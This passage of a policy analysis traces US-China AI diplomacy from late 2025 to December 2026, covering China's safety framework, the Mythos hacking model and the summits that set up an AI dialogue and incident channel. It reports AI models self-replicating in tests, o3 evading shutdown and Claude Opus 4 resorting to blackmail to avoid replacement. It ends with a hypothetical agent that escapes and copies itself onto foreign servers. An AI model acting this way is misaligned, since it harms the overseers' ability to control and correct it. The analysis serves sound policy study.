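Some Chinese readers thought the change was important. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy, including AI whose behaviour evolves beyond control. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said in a commentary on the regulator's website that the framework's aims extended to the "long-term survival of humanity".

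The state-backed laboratory was also funding research to measure the danger described in the framework. Its researchers placed 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden surge in workload or a cut in their computing resources. They checked whether each model recognised a need to act, showed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and confirmed that the copy had done its job. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The researchers had designed the situations to encourage copying, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

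### Medium-low priority

On 24 November 2025 CAICT, a state institute, published a 58-page report on AI safety. Two of the institute's staff had signed the Shanghai red lines in July. The report proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. AI Safety in China summarised the results.

- Severe risks that already occur in current systems get high priority.
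- Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they are likely but do limited harm.
- Loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence get "medium-low priority", because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon and the technology is immature.

The authors still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But because the scheme gives lower priority to risks from immature technology, it keeps a danger near the bottom of the list until the technology that causes it exists, and by then there may be little time to prepare. Ranking risks only by likelihood multiplied by harm might put a small chance of an irreversible disaster above frequent small data leaks.

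CAICT's companion report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model evaded a shutdown instruction in 7 of 100 trials, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time to avoid replacement. The report nevertheless describes governance worldwide as moving away from broad risks and towards the concrete problems that hold back industry. It presents this shift as progress, a view Lutnick would probably have shared.

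Other official and semi-official Chinese texts from the autumn mostly fit the lower ranking.

| Text | Date (2025) | Status | On control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 guidelines on AI emergencies | 22 September | Guidance for companies | Four grades of incident, none involving loss of control |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | 28 October | Binding, but its AI article adds no duties for developers | Nothing specific |
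| World Internet Conference expert report | November | Advice | Loss of control near superintelligence; halting risky experiments in an emergency |
| Arms control white paper | 27 November | Government policy | Weapons to stay under human control |

The expert report is the exception. The regulator that guided the framework also organises the conference, but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued for a law that would let the central government suspend development of especially dangerous AI, but conceded that China's legal experts did not agree on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

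Xi had asked for emergency response in April. In July, the United States took a step similar to China's emergency guidelines when its plan directed agencies to add AI to their procedures for handling cyber incidents. Both governments prepared for AI accidents at home in 2025, but neither arranged to notify the other if one happened.

### Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and several other fields, including illegal immigration, telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The American side's account was about trade. It did not acknowledge discussing AI, although Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had talked about chips.

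Both readouts of the Woodside meeting had mentioned AI, but after Busan only the Chinese one did, again without mentioning danger. Xi did not elaborate. AI Safety in China suggested that the remark might signal interest in reviving the official dialogue that had lapsed after Geneva. If so, Beijing could have wanted to revive the dialogue for the same reason it had gone to Geneva, which was to complain about chip controls.

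The Americans were silent because the two leaders had met to settle a trade fight over tariffs, rare earths and soybeans, and an administration that had mocked safety summits had nothing to gain from announcing talks about AI safety. Their silence doesn't mean Trump refused a proposal for talks, since there may not have been one.

### Belief, diplomacy or both

Sheehan and Singer ask whom the September framework was for, which is probably the best way to judge whether its drafters meant it. Some evidence suggests a foreign audience. The regulator published an official English translation, and the drafters presented the first version as carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, its main diplomatic offer on the subject. But the regulator released the new version at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where it would have reached many more foreign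 officials. At the UN, Chinese diplomats promoted a vaguer scheme for spreading AI through other countries' economies. The first framework had also led to domestic technical standards, some already in force, and ten days after the second appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly domestic, and this seems right. If Beijing cared only about its image, it would not need circuit breakers in a manual for its own companies, and it would hardly let a state institute publish a ranking that put loss of control near the bottom. But the lack of any binding rule on loss of control suggests that Beijing was not seriously afraid of it. Censorship has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in the framework. In August the State Council had told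 the whole country to adopt AI faster.

Most likely, Chinese technical advisers saw loss of control as a serious future possibility, while diplomats used the language of safe and controllable AI to win support among developing countries. American withdrawal made the diplomats' work easier, since China could now look like the responsible power by signing statements that Washington refused to sign. The party also had a motive of its own, since, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI beyond human control would be beyond the party's control too, which the party could dislike without fearing extinction.

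Li Yan, who studies technology and security at a leading Chinese national security think tank, accepted that loss of control was a common threat but did not treat it as a reason to trust the United States. In an interview that autumn, Li warned of two global dangers: people losing control of self-learning AI, and great powers misjudging each other. Li spent most of the rest of the interview attacking Washington for waging a "tech war".

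In 2025, cooperation barely reached the first of the four levels. The Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that followed Busan adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, which both countries could accept because it is mostly about development. The two governments issued no joint statement on AI risk, held no official AI talks and set up no exchange of information, and neither gave up anything because of the other. Xi did announce that AI would be on the agenda when China hosted the same summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, which was the nearest thing to a date for further discussion.

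## January to August 2026: models that can hack and the Beijing summit

Chinese experts were asking for new government talks on AI before Washington showed interest. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China mentions both in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Trump administration became interested in talks in April, after an American company built a model that was unusually good at hacking.

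### What Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance, and for many it wrote an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break into a system.

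One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

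Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so the British government's tests are useful. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

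Mythos did not stay ahead for long. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulation. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and the AI Security Institute later counted 3. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. In February the institute had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models beat that trend by a wide margin.

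### Why the Treasury was alarmed

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) names the chiefs of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and two others. The administration was then fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's labelling of the company as a supply-chain risk. But people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the worry was about the financial system, not the dispute with Anthropic.

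In *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, Mueller (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that banks had warned that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve's own payment systems. Fedwire, the main one, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives could not handle all of that traffic, so an outage might badly damage the economy. This explains why Bessent, the Treasury secretary, ended up running American diplomacy on AI. He later helped shape a June executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models.

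The danger in these events is misuse. The British testers had told Mythos to attack and given it access to a network. Anthropic and the institute call the model's hacking autonomous because it worked out the steps alone after a person had set the goal. The bank meeting, as officials described it, did not concern a model that ignores its operators. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

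As the Beijing summit came closer, American officials named more dangers, though still mostly ones that people cause.

- On 24 April a Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda, and that the two sides would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors. The remark appears in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*
- In early May The Wall Street Journal reported plans for regular talks on attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools, on autonomous weapons and on unexpected behaviour by AI models, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.
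- Just before the trip, Trump's aides spoke of concern about advanced Chinese models and wanted "a channel of communication" to avoid conflicts over their use, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump and China's Xi set talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade and AI* (2026).

"Unexpected behaviour" is the only item here that describes loss of control, and it comes from a newspaper's account of the agenda, not from a named official. In its April report on Bessent, the same newspaper reported that the administration was also monitoring runaway systems. So some people in the government were probably worried about loss of control, but officials did not publicly give it as a reason for the talks.

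The timing does suggest that Mythos was the trigger. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). Jake Sullivan said the administration's earlier indifference had "all changed in the past few weeks". The summit's timing was also partly luck, because Trump had meant to visit Beijing in March but postponed the trip over the war with Iran, according to Semafor's *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*. A March summit would have come before Anthropic announced Mythos, and AI risk would probably have received about as much attention as it had in Busan.

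### The summit in Beijing

Both governments kept expectations low. On 7 May a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry who would lead its side in AI talks, and the ministry said it had no information. An American official described the visit as an "opportunity" to "open up a conversation".

Trump and Xi held their formal talks on 14 May, with an economic agenda that Bessent had prepared with a Chinese vice premier. That day Bessent told CNBC (2026) that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices, so that non-state actors could not get the most powerful models. He said such discussions were possible only because the United States was ahead, and doubted they would be happening if China led by as much.

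The two presidents met again on 15 May at Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership compound. On the flight home, reporters asked Trump what kind of guardrails they had discussed. "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", he answered, adding that the two had "talked about possibly working together". The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports the exchange and notes that nobody had signed anything or set a schedule. Trump was less encouraging on Fox News, where he said he wanted "some guardrails" but found them hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

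Also on 15 May, the regulatory news service MLex reported in *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful models. This went well beyond what either government was saying. Asked that day about progress on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry offered only general support for open, inclusive and beneficial AI, according to Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?* (2026). Late that evening Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a long account of the summit, published as *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), which covers trade, Taiwan, Iran, Ukraine and student exchanges but does not mention AI.

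The White House published the American readout, *Fact Sheet* (2026), on 17 May. It covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths, new boards for trade and investment, and North Korea, but it too leaves out AI. On 19 May, a Chinese spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said in answer to a reporter's question that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua reported his statement in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no matching announcement, though Bessent told reporters that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

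These accounts are consistent if the presidents agreed to hold talks about guardrails but not on any particular guardrail. Bessent spoke of the protocol in the future tense, and Trump said "possibly". MLex's source may have described the plan to hold talks as a finished agreement, and the opening of MLex's report names no safeguard. The presidents may have reached an unwritten understanding that went further, but no official has described one since.

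It is harder to explain why neither main readout mentioned AI, especially as Bessent counted the planned talks on AI protocols among the summit's three most important achievements. *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, notes that the White House took up Xi's new phrase about "strategic stability". The Americans were willing to use Chinese wording, so they could have included AI if they had wanted to. They probably saw little to gain from it. The fact sheet's title addresses workers, farmers and industry, and Trump was telling television viewers that America led the AI race "by a lot". Semafor reported that support for the talks was uncertain in both US parties.

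After the Woodside summit in 2023, the White House said the talks would be about risk, while Beijing simply called them talks on AI. The Chinese statement in 2026 was also neutral. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and named no danger. Bessent gave the only purpose on record for the new dialogue, which was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The presidents had therefore promised a standing process, the second of the four levels, without a date, an agenda or an agreed reason for it.

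### Chinese reactions

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing at first saw Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting out Chinese users. Beijing later came to fear that American firms would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. Lee thinks this fear gives China a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. But it is a fear of American AI more than of AI in general, and China could also relieve it by building a comparable model of its own.

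Several Chinese experts did mention loss of control. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre where Xiao works, wanted the two countries to assess cross-border risks, including loss of control over AI agents, and to turn the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons into more detailed rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed loss of control in autonomous systems as a high-risk subject, along with cyberattacks and fraud. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's leading foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos and warned that losing control of AI could cause security problems in nuclear, biological, financial and other fields. It argued that only China and the United States could bring the rest of the world into an effective system of rules.

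That is the common-threat message nearly word for word, and it came from an institution that advises China's leaders. But these experts wrote during the week of a friendly state visit, when writers in Beijing had good reason to find subjects for cooperation. AI Safety in China also cautions that their views are not government policy. Cai insisted that exchanges be mutual and said China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessments that the United States defined alone.

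Other Chinese observers doubted American motives. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in private US-China exchanges, reports that some of them think Washington has historically sought negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead was small, and relied on pressure and restrictions when the lead was overwhelming. The lead was small in spring 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and the research group Epoch AI estimated an average gap of seven months. On a standard test of software repair, the best American models scored 79.2 percent and the best Chinese models 78.8 percent.

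The earlier record doesn't fit this theory well. The Biden administration asked for safety talks in 2023 and 2024, when the American lead was larger. The Trump administration dropped the subject in January 2025, just as DeepSeek was showing how much the lead had shrunk. The theory fits 2026 better, but an honest fear of misuse would lead to much the same behaviour. If a Chinese company was going to match Mythos within a year and publish the model for anyone to download, restricting the American model would only delay criminals. Geopolitechs adds that Washington has a commercial reason to want Chinese companies to wait for safety reviews if it makes its own companies wait.

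Suspicion also limits what the two sides could do together. Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing of models would let American agencies collect intelligence on Chinese companies, so they would refuse any inspection of a model's inner workings. Tests without that access would be easier to accept but might not prove much. Others worry that Congress or the next president would undo an agreement, or that a two-power deal would annoy the developing countries China claims to speak for. Some Americans also worry about spying. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told reporters that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

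### Xi in Shanghai

On 17 July, two months after the summit, Xi spoke about loss of control in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. With AI advancing so fast, he said, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent abuse and malicious use and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected these quotations from the official English text.

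Most of this was familiar, since Xi had asked the Politburo for monitoring, warning and emergency response in April 2025, and Chinese diplomats had been calling for human control of AI since 2023. But a phrase previously used by technical committees and scholars now came from the country's leader, in a prepared speech to foreign guests. Chinese officials study such speeches for guidance, so this one probably made it easier for a ministry to propose work on loss of control and harder for a delegation to dismiss the subject as academic, as American participants say the Chinese did in Geneva.

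The speech is weaker evidence that Beijing wanted to cooperate with Washington against this danger. Xi's call for a "consensus-based global governance framework" was aimed at a worldwide audience, and he made it at the conference where China had proposed its own international AI organisation a year earlier. He also mentioned loss of control alongside abuse and malicious use, which the phrase can cover in Chinese official writing. He spoke after Mythos and after Beijing had agreed to the dialogue, so the speech may show growing worry, or it may have been preparation for a subject the Americans were expected to raise in September.

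### Who can test and who can negotiate

By late July, the eight weeks Bessent had allowed were over and the talks had not begun. Quartz (2026) reported that the place, subjects and delegations were still undecided, and that China expected to take another month to choose which ministries to send. One source said Beijing wanted technical rather than political discussions, the opposite of what Americans remembered from Geneva.

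The gap between expertise and authority, which the Asia Society briefing finds in both governments, separates particular agencies on each side.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Can test advanced models | CAISI; the National Nuclear Security Administration, for nuclear and radiological risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and a few other institutes |
| Has some power over their release | No agency clearly; the Commerce Department can use export rules | Cyberspace Administration, which registers public chatbots and requires security assessments |
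| Speaks to the other side | Treasury, with the State Department as a candidate | Foreign and commerce ministries; a vice finance minister in the first contacts |

CAISI has more experience testing models than any other part of the US government, through voluntary agreements with five leading developers, but it cannot block a model. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. Bessent has the president's authority to negotiate, but his staff is small and his department has never had much to do with AI. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but its job is to spy on countries like China, so it would be an awkward choice for the first meetings.

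China's foreign ministry usually represents the country in AI talks, but it cannot test models and ranks too low to direct the agencies that regulate or build AI. The association that Beijing presents as its counterpart to Western safety institutes doesn't test models, although some of its members do. The Beijing Academy of AI, one of the more capable members, is on an American trade blacklist. The member institutes also lack CAISI's close working relations with developers, and apparently have no arrangement with the security services for testing models under classified conditions. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and the other officials whose advice would count most with Xi may never meet an American negotiator.

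The Carnegie Endowment wanted the two governments to start their dialogue by comparing how they test models for extreme risks, for example how they organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave. This is a sensible start, because neither side would have to give up a model or a secret. But CAISI and the Chinese laboratories would have to take part, and CAISI has not yet engaged seriously with China's safety researchers. Asia Society suggests nuclear and biological misuse as an early subject, since neither government wants those skills to spread, and American agencies have tested models for nuclear risk in classified settings since 2024. Hacking is more urgent but harder to discuss, because each government uses it against the other. Loss of control comes last in the briefing, as a subject for "the most optimistic scenario".

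Asia Society thinks this mismatch may limit the talks more immediately than mistrust does, and it helps to explain a summer spent choosing delegates. But governments can act without clear lines of responsibility when they are worried enough. Bessent and Powell gathered bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, even though no agency was clearly in charge of frontier AI. The dialogue with China, by contrast, had still not met at the start of September.

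## September to December 2026: the incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

By September 2026, the officials preparing to discuss AI had real accidents to consider. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations' sites, and more cases followed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) links the words "AI-related incidents" to the broadcaster's report on six more OpenAI cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. On 3 September, Xiao called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had held no official talks for more than two years while such incidents multiplied.

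Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks before these accidents came to light. On 21 July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the talks were expected shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

But the accidents may have influenced the agenda. In May Bessent had described the coming dialogue as a way to keep powerful models from terrorists and other rogue actors. By September he was working on a channel for incidents, which could include a model misbehaving as well as a person misusing one. This is only modest evidence that loss of control had become part of the American agenda, because Chinese leaders had taken the idea of an emergency line for AI seriously since 2023, and such a line would be just as useful after a criminal attack.

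### New York

On 20 and 21 September, American and Chinese teams met in New York for the eighth round of their trade consultations, which included talks on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a standard phrase. Three days later, China's commerce ministry listed what the round had covered, including tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. Its spokesperson added in a single sentence that the two sides had also held "their first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

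"First" is accurate only with the words "under the trade mechanism", since the 2024 Geneva talks on AI had nothing to do with trade. The clear advantage of the new setting is that both governments needed the trade talks to continue, and the ministers involved could make decisions. Trade officials had already met eight times, while the Geneva dialogue lapsed after one meeting.

The disadvantage is that trade officials negotiate by exchanging concessions, so either government could withhold the AI talks in a tariff dispute. Trade officials also can't test models, and neither government has said whether its technical experts took part.

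Bessent used the New York meetings mainly to press for the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The commerce ministry's account doesn't mention the channel.

### The text both governments published

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing published its own list of results the next day. Each document includes two sentences on a dialogue and one on a channel, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes these sentences together.

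| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

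The two texts match about as closely as the two versions of the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons did in 2024. After Woodside, by contrast, only the Americans had mentioned danger, and after the Beijing summit in May neither main readout had mentioned AI. This time both governments gave a purpose that included risk, named a month for the next exchange and announced the same new instrument. The word "next" also implies that both counted New York as the first.

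The text is very short, though. It doesn't mention human control or misuse, and it doesn't specify which risks the dialogue will cover, so officials could discuss only hackers or lost jobs and still comply. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and since September has called the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The administration uses SI to mean AI in general, not only systems beyond human ability. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry was more reserved, saying it "attaches importance" to the term and respects the switch, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and the State Council kept writing "AI".

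The channel was a small part of the visit. The governments also extended the trade truce by two months, and China agreed to buy American coal. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who valued the new working-level contacts. It also reported that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, separate from the incident channel.

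### What the presidents said in Washington

Hours before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The department can deter misuse by prosecuting people, but it can't prosecute a model that acts on its own. Two days before the meeting, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, and earlier in September he had called fears of AI a hoax.

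At the arrival ceremony, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The newspaper described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. That overstates Trump's part, since his remarks at the ceremony named AI as one subject for the talks, alongside security and technology, and spoke of common interests.

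The presidents then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. The only early official account was Chinese, and *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes it at length. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which was probably a complaint about chip controls. He also proposed that they "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and said that people must keep AI under control. His position on misuse was close to Bessent's, but he added the point about human control.

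According to the Chinese account, Trump also said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. If accurate, this is the closest Trump has come to the common-threat message. But it is a Chinese paraphrase, it uses the word he had just renounced, and it is hard to reconcile with his post that morning. The White House had published no account of its own by the next morning, and its fact sheet that night repeated neither Trump's remark nor Xi's point about human control.

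### October and early November

On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was asked whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, and said that Beijing wanted to keep talking to Washington but saw the United Nations as the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump had rejected a global mechanism the week before, so the two governments disagreed about what their bilateral talks should lead to.

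In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further, saying the two countries should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" together as well as guard against risks, and repeating that AI must stay under human control (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

Bessent described a more practical programme in a speech on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he announced that the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, and spoke of sharing methods for testing models and warning each other about incidents. Sharing test methods would reach the third of the four levels, exchange of information. An American laboratory could explain, without handing over a model, how it checks whether the model hides its abilities, and a Chinese laboratory could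 run the same check on its own models. The Carnegie Endowment had recommended starting this way.

Any such exchange would need CAISI, the US testing centre, and the Chinese laboratories to work together, and they had barely dealt with each other. A speech by the treasury secretary doesn't show that they had started working together.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year and came three days after Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

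Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi had discussed SI, had a strong interest in it and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump described only a shared view that guardrails are good, without any discussion of what they would be.

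Trump's tone had changed since September, when he wanted to leave AI where it was. But on the same day in Shenzhen, he also said that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control SI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. At a White House press conference the next day, Trump offered few results from the trip apart from a joint statement, according to Ordoñez's NPR report, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

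In China's November readout, Xi asked the two countries to work together more closely against the "safety risks" of AI and to make sure that people always keep control of it (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). He had already called human control a joint responsibility at the arrival ceremony in September, but in the Chinese account of the Oval Office talks that day he proposed joint prevention only of misuse and abuse. The November request is probably the clearest version of the common-threat message in either government's account of a summit, though it is only one sentence near the end of a list that includes drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud.

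In Xinhua's Chinese version of the readout, Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The English version leaves this out. Xinhua used Trump's term when reporting his remarks and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's, so Beijing has been willing to quote the new term but has not adopted it.

### The understanding on military decisions

The most specific result came from Bessent, on CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, quotes three versions of what Trump and Xi had agreed, all from the same interview:

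- humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These are different rules. The first would require a person to take part whenever an AI system picks a target or a drone changes course. The other two would leave small actions to machines, and they depend on the meaning of "major". A cyberattack that shuts down a port might or might not count. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean a general weighing the evidence for an hour or an operator pressing a key when prompted.

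China did not confirm the arrangement in either language version of the Shenzhen readout, and the declaration that Trump and Xi signed with Putin in Shenzhen also omits AI. By contrast, the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons appeared in both governments' readouts. A week after Bessent's interview, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026, TechRadar) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

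Bessent may have described a real conversation that Beijing chose not to publish. The content would not have troubled Beijing, whose 2025 arms control white paper had already called for weapons to stay under human control. Or he may have been interpreting Xi's general sentence about human control as a statement about war. Trump's NBC interview makes the second reading somewhat more likely, because Trump said the two had not defined any minimum guardrails, and a rule that people must take part in major military operations would be an obvious example of one. The understanding is best treated as one government's claim about a conversation.

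If the understanding is real, it goes beyond the Lima sentence because it covers conventional weapons, but neither addresses a system that escapes its developers' control. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

It is also unclear whether the two governments held the November exchange they had promised as part of the dialogue. The Chinese readouts from Shenzhen don't mention a session, and neither does the Reuters report on Bessent's interview. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since the September wording didn't specify who had to take part. If they do count it, the dialogue has involved trade negotiators and then heads of state, but not the people who test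 models.

### If an AI agent crossed the border

A hypothetical case shows how little the two governments have settled. Suppose an American company is testing an agent on its own network. The agent breaks into a cloud provider's servers in Shanghai, copies itself onto them and keeps running there. Nobody told it to do this, and so far it has caused no other damage.

1. The company notices that a very large file has left its network. The September agreement is between governments and places no duty on companies. Whether the company has to report the escape depends on American rules. It may prefer to try to delete the copy quietly.

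2. Washington learns of it and has to decide whether this is an "SI incident". Neither government has published a threshold. An official could reasonably argue that an escaped copy is the most serious kind of incident there is, or that nothing has happened yet.

3. Someone calls Beijing. The agreement names no office. Bessent negotiated the channel, CAISI could describe the model and the State Department talks to Beijing for a living, but no single office does all three.

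4. Someone in Beijing answers. It could be the commerce ministry, which reported on the September talks, or the foreign ministry, or the internet regulator, which has power over Chinese companies. The people with the most authority know about the subject, since Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sat in on the Shenzhen meeting with Wang Yi and the vice premier He Lifeng. Nobody has disclosed who would wake them up.

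5. The caller explains the problem. To find the copy, Chinese engineers would need network addresses, a way to recognise the file and some idea of how the agent hides. The agreement doesn't specify what a warning must contain.

6. The Chinese authorities find the servers and isolate them, or they don't. The agreement doesn't oblige them to act, to report what they found or to let anyone confirm that the copy is gone.

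Under the published text, the American government could stay silent and the Chinese government could ignore the call without breaking the agreement.

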